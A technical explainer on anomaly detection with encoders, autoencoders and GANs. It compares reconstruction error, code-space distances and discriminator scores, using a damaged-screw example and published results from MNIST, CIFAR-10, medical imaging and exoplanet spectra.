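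A reconstructed anomaly, such as the screw at (100, 0, 0), is one that the decoder rebuilds well, so its reconstruction error is low. A score computed on the existing encoding can often detect it. The screw's encoding is displaced from the normal ones, and a Mahalanobis distance detects that displacement. Such a score fails if the anomaly's encoding lies among normal ones. If the decoder is accurate on normal inputs, the same triangle inequality shows that an anomaly far from all of them cannot have both a low reconstruction error and exactly the same encoding as a normal input. It can still have a low error and an encoding very close to a normal one if the decoder's output changes steeply between neighbouring encodings.

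An outweighed anomaly changes the score by less than normal variation does, as with the damaged thread among 1,000 dropped coordinates. The scored vector, whether it is the encoding or the residual, still contains the information, so a score that weights the same vector better can reveal the anomaly.

The inspection results of Rippel and colleagues show how much changing the detector can improve anomaly detection on real images. On the same layer of features, the plain distance from the normal mean reached an AUROC of 0.829. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation raised it to 0.851, and the full Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between features, raised it to 0.967. On the features of all layers together, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary around the normal encodings, reached 0.781, while the Mahalanobis distance reached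 0.952. Someone who tried only the plain distance or the support vector machine might well have attributed the weaker results to the encoding.

Even when a repair exists, the engineer may not be able to find it without anomalies to learn from. Li and colleagues separate two sources of error in classifier features that closely match discarded and outweighed anomalies: features that do not differ between OOD and training inputs, and irrelevant features that swamp those that do. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the principal components that suited a given OOD test set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but components chosen for one test set made detection worse on others. A weighting that helps detect damaged threads may make rust harder to detect, and the engineer cannot tell from normal data alone which of the two to prepare for. The Mahalanobis distance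 is a reasonable default because it gives every direction the same weight relative to its normal variation, though there is probably a better choice for any particular defect.

### What training keeps and what it drops

An encoder's training objective determines what information it discards, and in the two most common cases one can predict roughly what that will be.

Training for reconstruction tends to drop the directions in which normal data vary least. In the three-measurement example, dropping the thread adds an average squared error of 0.01 per screw, dropping the brightness adds 25, and dropping the position adds 100. An encoding limited to two numbers therefore has the lowest error when it drops the thread. A linear autoencoder at its optimum keeps exactly the space spanned by the leading principal components, as Bouman and Heskes recall. Non-linear autoencoders follow curved surfaces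 where PCA has flat ones, but dropping a direction adds error in the same way.

A direction in the data may have low variance because it matters. A factory has good reasons to control the depth of a thread tightly and let the brightness of the photograph drift, but a sum of squared differences does not account for why one varies less than the other. *A Multi-Scale A Contrario method for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports this pattern in industrial photographs, where the first principal components hold the overall colour and texture, and defects, being small and local, show mostly in the last ones, which PCA users ordinarily discard. In its example, a defect that is very hard to see in any of the five raw images stands out in the last three components.

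Rippel and colleagues measured this effect by removing the principal components that held the least variance in normal images. The AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.934 when the removed components together held only 1% of the variance, and to 0.871 when they held 5%. Keeping only the components with the last 1% gave an AUROC of 0.961, within the statistical error of the full result. Most of the information needed to detect defects was thus available in the components that a conventional reduction to "99% of the variance" deletes. Keeping only the last 0.01%, however, which was on average about 16 of the 272 features, lowered the AUROC to 0.896.

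These components came from a network already trained on a large and varied collection of photographs. Features that hardly vary across pictures of defect-free screws could vary a lot in that collection, so the network could learn them. Rippel and colleagues argue that an encoder trained from scratch on defect-free images alone would struggle to do so. An autoencoder did much worse in their comparison, which is consistent with this argument but does not isolate the cause, since the two systems also differ in architecture and in how they compute the score.

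Training for classification discards information that does not help to tell the classes apart, however much it varies in the normal data. A network can distinguish trucks from cars without a feature for fur, so it may give a dog features similar to those of trucks. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance on its features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, and the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. Similarly, a classifier trained on images from a single domain, such as one hospital's scanner, can discard the information that identifies the domain, because it is the same for every class.

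The loss is sometimes less complete than this reasoning suggests. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examines a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, whose encodings have 512 dimensions. A simple classifier using the first 9 principal components was right 94.1% of the time, as often as with all 512. Using components 10 to 512, it was right only 20.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training had still left some variation along those 503 directions, although they were nearly useless for the task. OOD images and adversarial images (images altered slightly to mislead the network) varied more along them than normal images did, enough for the Mahalanobis distance to exploit. The training objective does not guarantee that this structure will survive for any given anomaly, and a designer who keeps only the components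 useful for the task would remove it.

Discarding information can also help. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) looks for unusual exoplanets in transit spectra, which record starlight that has passed through a planet's atmosphere. It compares detectors on the full spectra with the same detectors on an autoencoder's short encoding of them. Every detector did better on the encoding, which also gave the best result at each noise level. This is consistent with the rule that processing cannot raise T, because T limits the best possible score, and a one-class support vector machine or a clustering method on a noisy spectrum may fall far short of that limit. An encoding that removes the noise and keeps the anomaly makes it easier for such a method to detect. The same effect appears in the 1,000 dropped coordinates of the screw example, where the plain squared error has an AUROC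 of about 0.525 over all of them and practically 1 over the thread alone.

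## Scoring with an autoencoder: the code, the reconstruction error, or both

To detect damaged screws with an autoencoder, an engineer chooses how many numbers the code will have and trains the autoencoder on photographs of undamaged screws to minimise the average reconstruction error. The engineer can then score a new photograph by how unusual its code is, by its reconstruction error, or by both.

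Reconstruction error is the more traditional choice. It relies on the assumption that a network trained only on normal data will reconstruct normal inputs better than anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning systems, still includes reconstruction error among its detectors, but warns that expressive autoencoders sometimes reconstruct out-of-distribution inputs with low error. For the same reason, *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the autoencoder only to learn a code and detects anomalies with a one-class support vector machine.

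Each choice leaves some anomalies undetected:

| Score | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or density in the code | Inputs with unusual codes, however well the decoder rebuilds them | Discarded anomalies, and anomalies that shift the code less than normal variation does |
| Reconstruction error | Inputs that the decoder rebuilds badly, even if their codes are ordinary | Reconstructed anomalies, and anomalies that add less error than normal inputs vary by |
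| Both together | Inputs that are unusual in either respect | Anomalies with an ordinary code and an ordinary error |

### Zero error far from the data

Bouman and Heskes start from PCA, where the failure of reconstruction error is easiest to prove. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are the principal directions that PCA keeps. These columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. Write a centred input x as a row of n numbers. Its code is xV and its reconstruction is xVVᵀ. Now take any d numbers c and construct the input a = cVᵀ. Its reconstruction is

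aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so its error is exactly zero, whatever c is. To put a far from all the training data, start at the edge of the cloud of projected training points and move outwards along the kept directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from a to a training point is at least the distance between a and that point's projection, and this grows without limit.

The proof also applies to a linear autoencoder trained to its global optimum. Its encoder is VC for some invertible matrix C and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, so their product is VVᵀ, as in PCA.

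Most modern autoencoders are non-linear, often because they contain ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes give a simple example with two-dimensional training data on the diagonal, at points α(1, 1). An autoencoder with a one-number code can reconstruct all of these points with zero error if its bias is large enough to keep the encoder's unit positive throughout the training data. The unit then acts as a linear function, even for a point c(1, 1) with a huge c, so the autoencoder reconstructs that point with zero error too.

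They expect something similar in larger networks. Far enough out in some direction, no more ReLU units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear map. But that map may not reconstruct its inputs, because the encoder and decoder may no longer match outside the training data. The reconstruction error can then rise again with distance, so the proof for PCA does not extend to every ReLU network.

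Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data drawn from one Gaussian cluster, two Gaussian clusters, or a noisy parabola, with 100 points per distribution. Most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, and one network for the parabola had layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2. With ReLU units and a single cluster, they found a region of near-perfect reconstruction (error below 0.1) well outside the data, where the error was lower than in much of the region occupied by the normal points. The parabola gave even larger regions of this kind with both architectures. With two clusters, a low-error region appeared in the gap between them.

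Sigmoid units, which flatten out for very large and very small inputs, did better on the single cluster because the region of good reconstruction ended roughly where the data did. With two clusters, there was still a band between them where the reconstruction error was lower than at many normal points. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks, so they are at best a partial remedy.

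### Anomalies between normal classes

Bouman and Heskes also tested images from MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7. The encoder and the decoder each had two convolutional layers, and the code was only two numbers, so they could search it completely. They decoded each point on a grid into an image, passed this image through the autoencoder, and measured the reconstruction error.

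The point (−4.2, −5.2), outside the region of the normal codes, decoded to a shape that had features of the training digits but resembled none of them. This image had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. (These figures are probably sums over pixels, since the average squared difference between pixel values from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.) A second autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, produced a blend of a 0 and a 1 when it decoded a point where the codes of the two classes meet. The blend had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image was 1.61.

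The size of these gaps is somewhat misleading, because an image generated by the decoder contains only details it can produce, while a real handwritten digit has details that two numbers cannot store. The experiment proves that badly misjudged inputs exist but gives little evidence of how often a camera would produce one. Bouman and Heskes add that the effect depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed, and that low-error regions sometimes vanished in one training epoch and reappeared in the next. One such region contained only 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a user would probably want the detector to accept. An engineer with only normal data can't tell from a good training run whether the detector will fail later.

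The blend of 0 and 1 is also a problem for scores computed from the code. Suppose the code is a single number, and normal codes form two equally common clusters around −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 25 + 1 = 26. An anomaly with a code of 0 is five standard deviations from the center of either cluster, but its Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean is zero, so it appears more normal than practically every normal input. A density model with two clusters, or the distance to the nearest normal code, would fix this.

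If the classes touch, there is no gap between them that a better score could detect. In the experiment with three digits, the 7s filled the space between the 4s and the 5s. Bouman and Heskes conclude that anomalies can go undetected where normal classes border each other in the code, and that neither distance nor density in the code is always reliable.

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) explain geometrically why errors are low between classes. Suppose the normal data lie on two lines that cross at the origin. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both lines exactly must also reconstruct every sum of a point on one and a point on the other, and these sums fill the plane. An anomaly in the plane but on neither line therefore has zero error. A non-linear autoencoder could reconstruct only the two lines, but the usual training objective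 doesn't require this, because it is computed without inputs from elsewhere in the plane. On the MNIST task with 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, Yamaç and colleagues expect a 1 to go undetected for this reason and an 8 to produce a large error.

A 1 may also be easy to reconstruct because it is simple. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, which looks for new physics in particle collisions at CERN, lists "complexity bias" as a well-known cause of such failures. With this bias, an autoencoder trained on complicated data often reconstructs simpler data well, even if it has never seen any.

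### Combining the two scores

If an anomaly has a low reconstruction error but an unusual code, adding a distance in the code should reveal it. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, proposed this after seeing autoencoders of several designs reconstruct some OOD digits with less error than many normal ones. They suspected that these digits lay close to the surface of images that the decoder can produce, but far along it from the training data. Their score is a weighted sum,

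s(x) = α M(g(x)) + β R(x),

where M is the Mahalanobis distance of the code from the mean normal code and R is the reconstruction error. The weight α is 1 divided by the standard deviation of M on held-out normal images, and β is the same for R, so that neither term dominates merely because of its units.

They tested the score on MNIST by training on one digit at a time and treating the other nine as OOD. In their main comparison, which uses one code size per digit, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3 and from 0.778 to 0.836 for the digit 8. It barely differed for the digit 1 (0.999 against 0.998) and fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5.

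Training on a single digit avoids the problem of gaps between normal classes, and Denouden and colleagues left normal data with several classes to future work. Zong and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, published a method the same year that can handle such data. Their model, DAGMM, joins the code and two measures of reconstruction quality into one vector v. The two measures are the length of the reconstruction error relative to the length of the input, and the cosine of the angle between the input and its reconstruction. A mixture of K Gaussian clusters then describes the distribution of v, and the anomaly score is

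E(v) = −log Σₖ φₖ N(v; μₖ, Σₖ),

where φₖ is the share of the k-th cluster, N is the Gaussian density, and μₖ and Σₖ are that cluster's mean and covariance. An input scores high if no cluster makes its combination of code and error likely. This can reveal an anomaly whose code and error are both ordinary separately but rarely occur together, which a weighted sum can miss.

DAGMM trains the autoencoder and the mixture together. Zong and colleagues argue that earlier methods, which compressed the data before estimating a density, could lose information that the density model needed. They report improvements of up to 14% over earlier methods in the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. Joint training helps the code preserve what is useful for modelling the training data, but it cannot tailor the code to a kind of anomaly that is absent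 from those data.

Some anomalies still pass both parts of a combined score. The blended digit does if the score measures distance from the overall mean, and it may also pass a mixture model if the normal clusters touch. Others are outweighed anomalies, like the damaged thread among 1,000 dropped coordinates. *Latent-Insensitive Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection* (Battikh and Lenskiy, 2021) gives an example for a linear autoencoder.

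The normal data have three independent coordinates with variances 1, 0.2 and 0.01, and the code keeps only the first coordinate. A normal point that is one standard deviation out along the second coordinate has a squared error of 0.2. An anomaly at 0.45 along the third coordinate also has a squared error of about 0.2, although it is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the two points have the same first coordinate, they also have the same code, so no score based on the code and the squared error can distinguish them.

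The two extra measures in DAGMM do not solve this for PCA on centred data. The part of the input that PCA drops, which is the reconstruction error, is perpendicular to the reconstruction, so both measures follow from the length of the code and the length of the error. With 1,000 input coordinates and 10 components, the inputs that share a code form a 990-dimensional flat set, and those that also share an error length form a 989-dimensional sphere within it. The error length is still valuable because it limits how far an undetected input can be from its reconstruction.

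Using two scores also adds false alarms unless the engineer adjusts the thresholds.

### Choosing the code size

A small code discards more of the input, and a large one lets the decoder rebuild more anomalies. The full results of Denouden and colleagues show the consequences for each score. These are their AUROCs for autoencoders trained on the digit 5:

| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
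|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| 32 | 0.807 | 0.944 |
| 128 | 0.732 | 0.885 |
| 512 | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| 798 | 0.731 | 0.635 |

Reconstruction error works best with the smallest code. The combined score is poor at that size, probably because many other digits get two-number codes similar to those of a 5, so the Mahalanobis distance adds more noise than information. With 32 numbers, the decoder rebuilds other digits better, which weakens the reconstruction error, but their codes are unusual enough for the distance to compensate. With several hundred numbers, both scores do badly. The distance may be less reliable there because a large covariance matrix is hard to estimate from the roughly 5,000 training images of one digit, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

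The poor result for the digit 5 in the main comparison therefore comes from using a code size that suits reconstruction error. When each score uses its own best size, the combined score performs better, at 0.944 versus 0.920. But finding those sizes required labelled anomalies, which the engineer usually lacks.

The best code size also depends on how complex the normal data are compared with the anomalies. Autoencoders trained on the digit 1 had an AUROC of at least 0.998 from reconstruction error at all ten code sizes, from 2 to 798. For autoencoders trained on the digit 2, the AUROC was 0.900 at best and 0.652 with the largest code. Complexity bias would predict this, since almost every other digit is more complicated than a 1. A 2 is complicated enough that a decoder trained on it may also be able to draw simpler digits.

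Cai, Chen and Cheng give a more theoretical argument for small codes in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (MICCAI 2024). They reject the claim that autoencoders fail because they learn to copy every input. If the layer before the code has D numbers and the code has d, they argue, exact copying is impossible when d is less than D/2. Their proof counts equations and unknowns in the two linear layers around the code. A simpler argument gives a stronger result, because the product of these layers has rank at most d and so cannot be the identity for any d below D. The network may still copy the particular anomalies that occur, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it rebuilds some abnormal regions even with a small code.

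Their main argument is about what the code should contain. They assume that an abnormal image Xa is a healthy image Xn plus a lesion, and that the ideal autoencoder reconstructs the healthy image in both cases. The reconstruction error of an abnormal image is then exactly the squared size of the lesion. For this to happen, the code Z should satisfy

I(Xn; Z) = H(Xn) and I(Xa; Z) = H(Xn),

where H is the entropy, the average amount of information in a random image, and I is the mutual information, the amount that the code carries about the image. In other words, the code should carry everything about the healthy anatomy and nothing about the lesion. Cai and colleagues conclude that the entropy of the code should be as low as possible without falling below that of normal images.

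Such a code is designed to make every lesion a discarded anomaly. If patients' underlying anatomy varies in the same way as that of healthy people, the codes of the two groups have identical distributions, and every encoding-only score has an AUROC of 0.5. The argument therefore supports small codes only for detectors that use reconstruction error. An engineer who plans to measure distances in the code needs one that changes when a lesion is present.

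Even with reconstruction error, a small lesion can go undetected for the same reason a hairline crack can. In the theory, the error on healthy images is zero, but a real autoencoder with a four-number code blurs healthy anatomy too. The assumption that illness adds something to a healthy image also fits a tumour better than an enlarged heart.

The entropy condition itself is problematic because an ordinary encoder computes the code from the image without randomness. The entropy of the code on normal images can therefore never exceed the entropy of the images, so penalising excess entropy on normal training data would have no effect. The engineer can instead control the code's capacity to represent other inputs, which Cai and colleagues do in their experiments by changing the number of dimensions.

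The experiments support small codes for reconstruction error. On RSNA, a set of chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.605 with 128 numbers in the code, 0.729 with 4, and 0.665 with 1. On a second set of chest X-rays, VinDr-CXR, it rose from 0.486 with 128 numbers to 0.613 with 4. The best codes for brain scans were larger. On one set, the AUROC peaked at 0.871 with 32 numbers and fell to 0.366, well below chance, with 1. On another, BraTS2021, it peaked at 0.826 with 16. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of healthy brain scans.

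They also report that a plain autoencoder with the best code size outperforms three more elaborate designs, including a variational autoencoder. But they chose that size using the evaluation results, which they call undesirable, and kept the other designs' codes at 16 numbers. When all four used 16 numbers, the three elaborate designs did slightly better than the plain autoencoder on RSNA. So tuning the code size can matter more than choosing among these designs, but the comparison doesn't show that the plain autoencoder is the best of them.

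### Training the decoder to rebuild less

Changing the code size is a crude way to keep an autoencoder from reconstructing anomalies, and several later methods change the training objective instead. These methods address a problem that the CMS Collaboration describes formally. Ordinary training requires a low error on normal inputs but does not constrain the error elsewhere, so the region of low error can extend well beyond the normal data.

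The normalised autoencoder, an earlier method that the CMS Collaboration builds on, turns the reconstruction error R(x) into a probability density p(x) = exp(−R(x))/Ω, where the constant Ω makes the total probability 1. Inputs with a lower error therefore have a higher density. Training minimises the average error on normal inputs minus the average error on samples drawn from p. A random walk that tends towards lower errors produces these samples. If the walk reaches a low-error region that contains no normal data, training raises the error there. This resembles Bouman and Heskes's search on a grid, but it happens repeatedly during training and can work in many more dimensions.

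The samples are only approximate, because the walk has to be short, and the objective can make training unstable. The CMS Collaboration therefore minimises the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the training data, which is the average distance the samples would have to move to match the data's distribution. On simulated jets (sprays of particles), the new version separated a wide range of hypothetical dark-matter signals from ordinary jets without training on any examples of the signals. A standard autoencoder failed at the same task.

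Yamaç and colleagues instead add an artificial perturbation to a normal input and train the autoencoder to return something close to the original and far from the perturbed version. The required distance from the perturbed version grows with the size of the perturbation. They report better detection on standard benchmarks, but their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the perturbations reach. Battikh and Lenskiy use real inputs from a related dataset as negative examples, and retrain only the layer that produces the code so that these inputs reconstruct badly. In their three-coordinate example, training on negative examples that differ from normal data along the third coordinate makes the encoder add a large multiple γ of that coordinate to the code. The squared error then becomes roughly y² + γ²z², where y and z are the second and third coordinates, and the previously hidden anomaly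 becomes detectable. The method works here because the negative examples vary in the same direction as the anomaly.

These methods can make the code less useful for detection. An autoencoder that replaces every anomaly with a nearby normal input tends to give the anomaly a normal code as well. Yamaç and colleagues predict that as training improves, anomalies will move towards the normal classes in the code, and a classifier that separates the two may do worse. They also train a second autoencoder on the code of the first, and note that it cannot use anything the first has discarded. An engineer who uses these methods should therefore be wary of adding a distance in the code to the score, or should compute that distance from a different encoder.

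### When compression helps

The exoplanet study *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* is the best evidence here for scoring the code. It uses 69,099 simulated spectra, each with 52 wavelength bins, of planets that the European Space Agency's Ariel mission might observe. This count excludes small planets and spectra with weak features. The study labels an atmosphere anomalous if carbon dioxide makes up more than 5% of its trace gases, and normal if it makes up less than 0.01%. The autoencoder compresses the 52 values to 8 and was trained only on normal spectra with added noise.

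Besides reconstruction error, the study tested three detectors. K-means represents the normal data by ten central points and scores an input by its distance to the nearest one. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how densely normal points surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. The third is a one-class support vector machine (SVM). The table gives AUROCs, with noise in parts per million (ppm) of the star's light:

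| Noise | Reconstruction error | K-means, spectrum | K-means, code | LOF, spectrum | LOF, code | SVM, spectrum | SVM, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ppm | 0.9978 | 0.9808 | 0.9956 | 0.9960 | 0.9995 | 0.9731 | 0.9994 |
| 20 ppm | 0.9565 | 0.9724 | 0.9921 | 0.9411 | 0.9940 | 0.9501 | 0.9894 |
| 30 ppm | 0.8925 | 0.9482 | 0.9824 | 0.8418 | 0.9785 | 0.9132 | 0.9641 |
| 50 ppm | 0.7910 | 0.8835 | 0.9536 | 0.6598 | 0.9155 | 0.8241 | 0.8781 |

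For K-means and LOF, the advantage of the code grew steadily with the noise. Reconstruction error was competitive only at low noise. It beat K-means on the code at 10 ppm but was far behind at 50 ppm.

A rough calculation shows why noise has this effect. Suppose each of the 52 bins has independent noise with variance σ², and a linear encoder keeps 8 perpendicular directions. The squared length of the noise then has a standard deviation of σ²√(2 × 52), or about 10.2σ², in the full spectrum and σ²√(2 × 8) = 4σ² in the code. An anomaly that shifts the spectrum entirely within the 8 kept directions adds the same amount to the squared distance in both spaces, so it stands out about 2.5 times as clearly in the code. If the code retains only a fraction f of the squared shift, the anomaly is still clearer in the code when f exceeds 4/10.2, or about 0.39, so compression can help a distance score even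 when it discards more than half of the squared shift.

Reconstruction error does worse because it measures the other 44 directions, which contain most of the noise and only the part of the anomaly that the code has dropped. The calculation leaves out the natural variation among planets and the non-linearity of the real encoder, but it fits the pattern in the table.

The gain depends on the anomaly leaving enough of a trace in the code. The study describes its compression as nearly lossless, but in its example of a CO₂-rich spectrum the decoder misses key features, so the description is reliable only for normal spectra. CO₂ was also the only anomaly tested. In earlier work on the full spectra, it was the hardest of four gases to detect, but the other three may not be easier to detect from the code, because a gas that is conspicuous in the full spectrum may leave little trace in an 8-number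 code that the autoencoder learned without it.

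## Scoring with a GAN: the discriminator and the generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into an artificial image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. If the real images show undamaged screws, either network might help to detect damaged ones. D might give an image of a damaged screw a low probability of being real, and G might be unable to produce a similar image.

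Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the training objective

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average is over real images x and the second over random vectors z. Training alternates between the two networks. One step changes D to increase V, which raises its output on real images and lowers it on generated ones. The next step changes G to decrease V, which moves the generated images towards those that D rates as real. Early in training, D rejects nearly all generated images and log(1 − D(G(z))) hardly responds to changes in G. In that phase one can instead train G to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same fixed point.

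### The discriminator's output

The simplest anomaly score from a GAN is 1 − D(x). To see what it measures, hold G fixed and look for the best possible D. Write p_data for the density of real images and p_gen for the density of generated ones. Then

V = ∫ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.

If D can take any value at each x, one can maximise the expression in brackets separately at each point. With a = p_data(x), b = p_gen(x) and y = D(x), the derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

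D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

D* is 3/4 where real images are three times as dense as generated ones. It is 1/2 wherever the two densities are equal and nonzero, however common or rare such images are. Where both densities are zero, the bracketed expression is zero for every y, so the objective does not determine D*. An anomaly that resembles neither real nor generated images falls in this region.

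Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that the best generator has p_gen = p_data, in which case D* is 1/2 on all normal inputs. With an imperfect generator, D* varies, but the variation has little to do with anomalies. D* drops below 1/2 on any normal image that G produces too often.

For example, suppose that real and generated points both have a standard normal first coordinate and a second coordinate of 0. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere is optimal, but it gives the point (0, 50) the same score as any real point. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 on the line where the second coordinate is 0 and outputs 0 elsewhere is equally good by the training objective, and so is one that outputs 1 elsewhere. Training therefore permits sensitivity to the second coordinate but doesn't require it.

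A real network may react to the anomaly by accident. Take the discriminator D(u, v) = σ(w₁u + w₂v + c), where σ is the logistic function. In this example v is always 0 during training, so w₂ has no effect on the output and keeps its random starting value. Suppose w₁ and c have settled at 0. If w₂ started at −0.1, the output at the anomaly (0, 50) is σ(−5), about 0.007, and the detector flags the point. If w₂ started at 0.1, the output is about 0.993, so the anomaly is rated more real than the normal points, which all score 0.5. In practice, the generator has usually produced points off the line earlier in training, and D may retain some of its response to them. But nothing in the objective preserves that response once the generator has improved.

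The discriminator fails here because it learns only what distinguishes real inputs from the generator's current output. It receives the whole input, and the same network could easily separate (0, 50) from (0, 0) after training on suitable negative examples. A narrow encoder that dropped the second coordinate would instead give both points the same encoding. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard, 2018) quotes the original GAN's author as saying that the discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things" and is probably useful only if the generator's output resembles the anomalies one expects.

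### The generator's closest match

AnoGAN, which Schlegl and colleagues introduced for medical images in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (2017), relies mainly on the generator. After training on normal images, it takes a new image x and searches by gradient descent for the vector z whose image G(z) is closest to x. It then computes two distances:

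L_R = Σ |x − G(z)| and L_D = Σ |f_D(x) − f_D(G(z))|.

L_R compares the pixels of the two images, and L_D compares their features f_D, the activations of an intermediate layer of the discriminator. The anomaly score is (1 − λ)L_R + λL_D, with a weight λ between 0 and 1.

L_R is a reconstruction error in which a search replaces the encoder, so it can miss anomalies that the generator is able to produce. In the two-coordinate example, let G(z) = (z, 0) and suppose that the discriminator ignores the second coordinate in all its layers. The three scores are then as follows:

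| Input | 1 − D(x) | Distance in D's features | Distance to closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a normal point | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 50) | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| (6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The distance to the generator's closest match detects (0, 50) as an anomaly, because G produces only points on the line. But no score in the table detects (6, 0), although a normal point lies at least that far from the mean only about twice in a billion cases. The real and generated densities are equal there, and G reproduces the point exactly from z = 6.

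Haloui and colleagues address this by penalising improbable vectors z during the search. In a simple version for the example, the search minimises (u − z)² + z² for a point (u, 0), which gives z = u/2. The squared error is then 9 for the point at 6 and 0.25 for a point at 1. The penalty has much the same effect as adding a distance measured in the code space to an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

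A generator that covers only part of the normal data also causes false alarms. Haloui and colleagues trained a standard GAN on two-dimensional data with seven clusters, and its generator ended up producing points from only one. Normal points from the other six would have large errors. They switched to a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator, the critic, can output any number but may not change faster than its input does. Training the critic maximises the difference between its average output on real data and on generated data, which approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The new generator covered all seven clusters, though it also produced some points outside them.

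The critic's output looked useful for finding anomalies in this two-dimensional experiment. But on MNIST, with the digits 1 to 9 as normal data, it failed to separate the 0s from the normal digits. The closest-match error from the same kind of GAN separated more than half of the 0s well. Haloui and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of dimensions, which is 784 for an MNIST image.

To avoid a new search for every image, they then trained an encoder g to minimise the squared difference between x and G(g(x)), with the generator fixed. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of anomalies found. The area was 0.97 when the anomalous digit was 0 but only 0.51 when it was 1. A random ranking would score a little over a third, because anomalies make up that share of the test set. The poor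 result for 1s fits the complexity bias seen in autoencoders.

### ALAD and the discriminator's features

*Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Romain and colleagues, 2018) introduces ALAD, which trains the encoder together with the GAN. ALAD took about 10 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 small images, while AnoGAN's search took more than 10 seconds.

ALAD has three discriminators, each of which takes a pair of inputs. D_xz learns to tell a real image with its code, (x, g(x)), from a generated image with its random vector, (G(z), z). Its objective is

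E[log D_xz(x, g(x))] + E[log(1 − D_xz(G(z), z))].

At the optimum the two kinds of pairs have the same distribution, but practical training often stops short of this, and G(g(x)) may then differ from x even for normal images. ALAD therefore adds D_xx, which learns to tell (x, x) from (x, G(g(x))), and D_zz, which does the same for random vectors and their reconstructions. The anomaly score uses the features f_xx in the last hidden layer of D_xx:

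A(x) = ‖f_xx(x, x) − f_xx(x, G(g(x)))‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two feature vectors.

Zenati and colleagues prefer the features to the output of D_xx because the output should become uninformative once training has succeeded. The features can still differ in that case, because the output depends on them only through one weighted sum. A difference that leaves this sum unchanged contributes to A(x) without affecting the output. But the objective doesn't require anomalies to produce such a difference, so whether the features help is an empirical question.

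Zenati and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They treated one class at a time as normal and the other nine as anomalous, and averaged the AUROCs:

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of D_xx | 0.504 | 0.540 |
| Distance in the features of D_xx | 0.575 | 0.607 |
| Sum of absolute pixel differences | 0.578 | 0.607 |
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 0.583 | 0.601 |

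The discriminator's output was close to useless, as the theory predicts. The features did better than the output but no better than a plain comparison of pixels, and none of the scores was good. The features had a clearer advantage on tabular data. On a small set of heart-rhythm records, they reached an F1 score of 0.515, against 0.473 for absolute differences between inputs and 0.382 for the discriminator's output. An isolation forest, which separates points by random splits and uses no neural network, scored higher than all three, at 0.530.

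ALAD also missed anomalies that it reconstructed well. With the digit 3 as the normal class, it reconstructed 2s and 5s fairly accurately, though the results looked somewhat like 3s. With cars as the normal class, it did the same for trucks and ships.

### Changing what the generator produces

If the discriminator learns only to reject what the generator produces, an engineer can try to make the generator's output more like anomalies. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2018) points out that this happens briefly in ordinary training, when the generator's nearly random early images act as weak anomalies. As its images approach the normal data, the discriminator's boundary tightens around that data. If training continues, the generated and normal distributions merge and the discriminator's output drifts towards 1/2.

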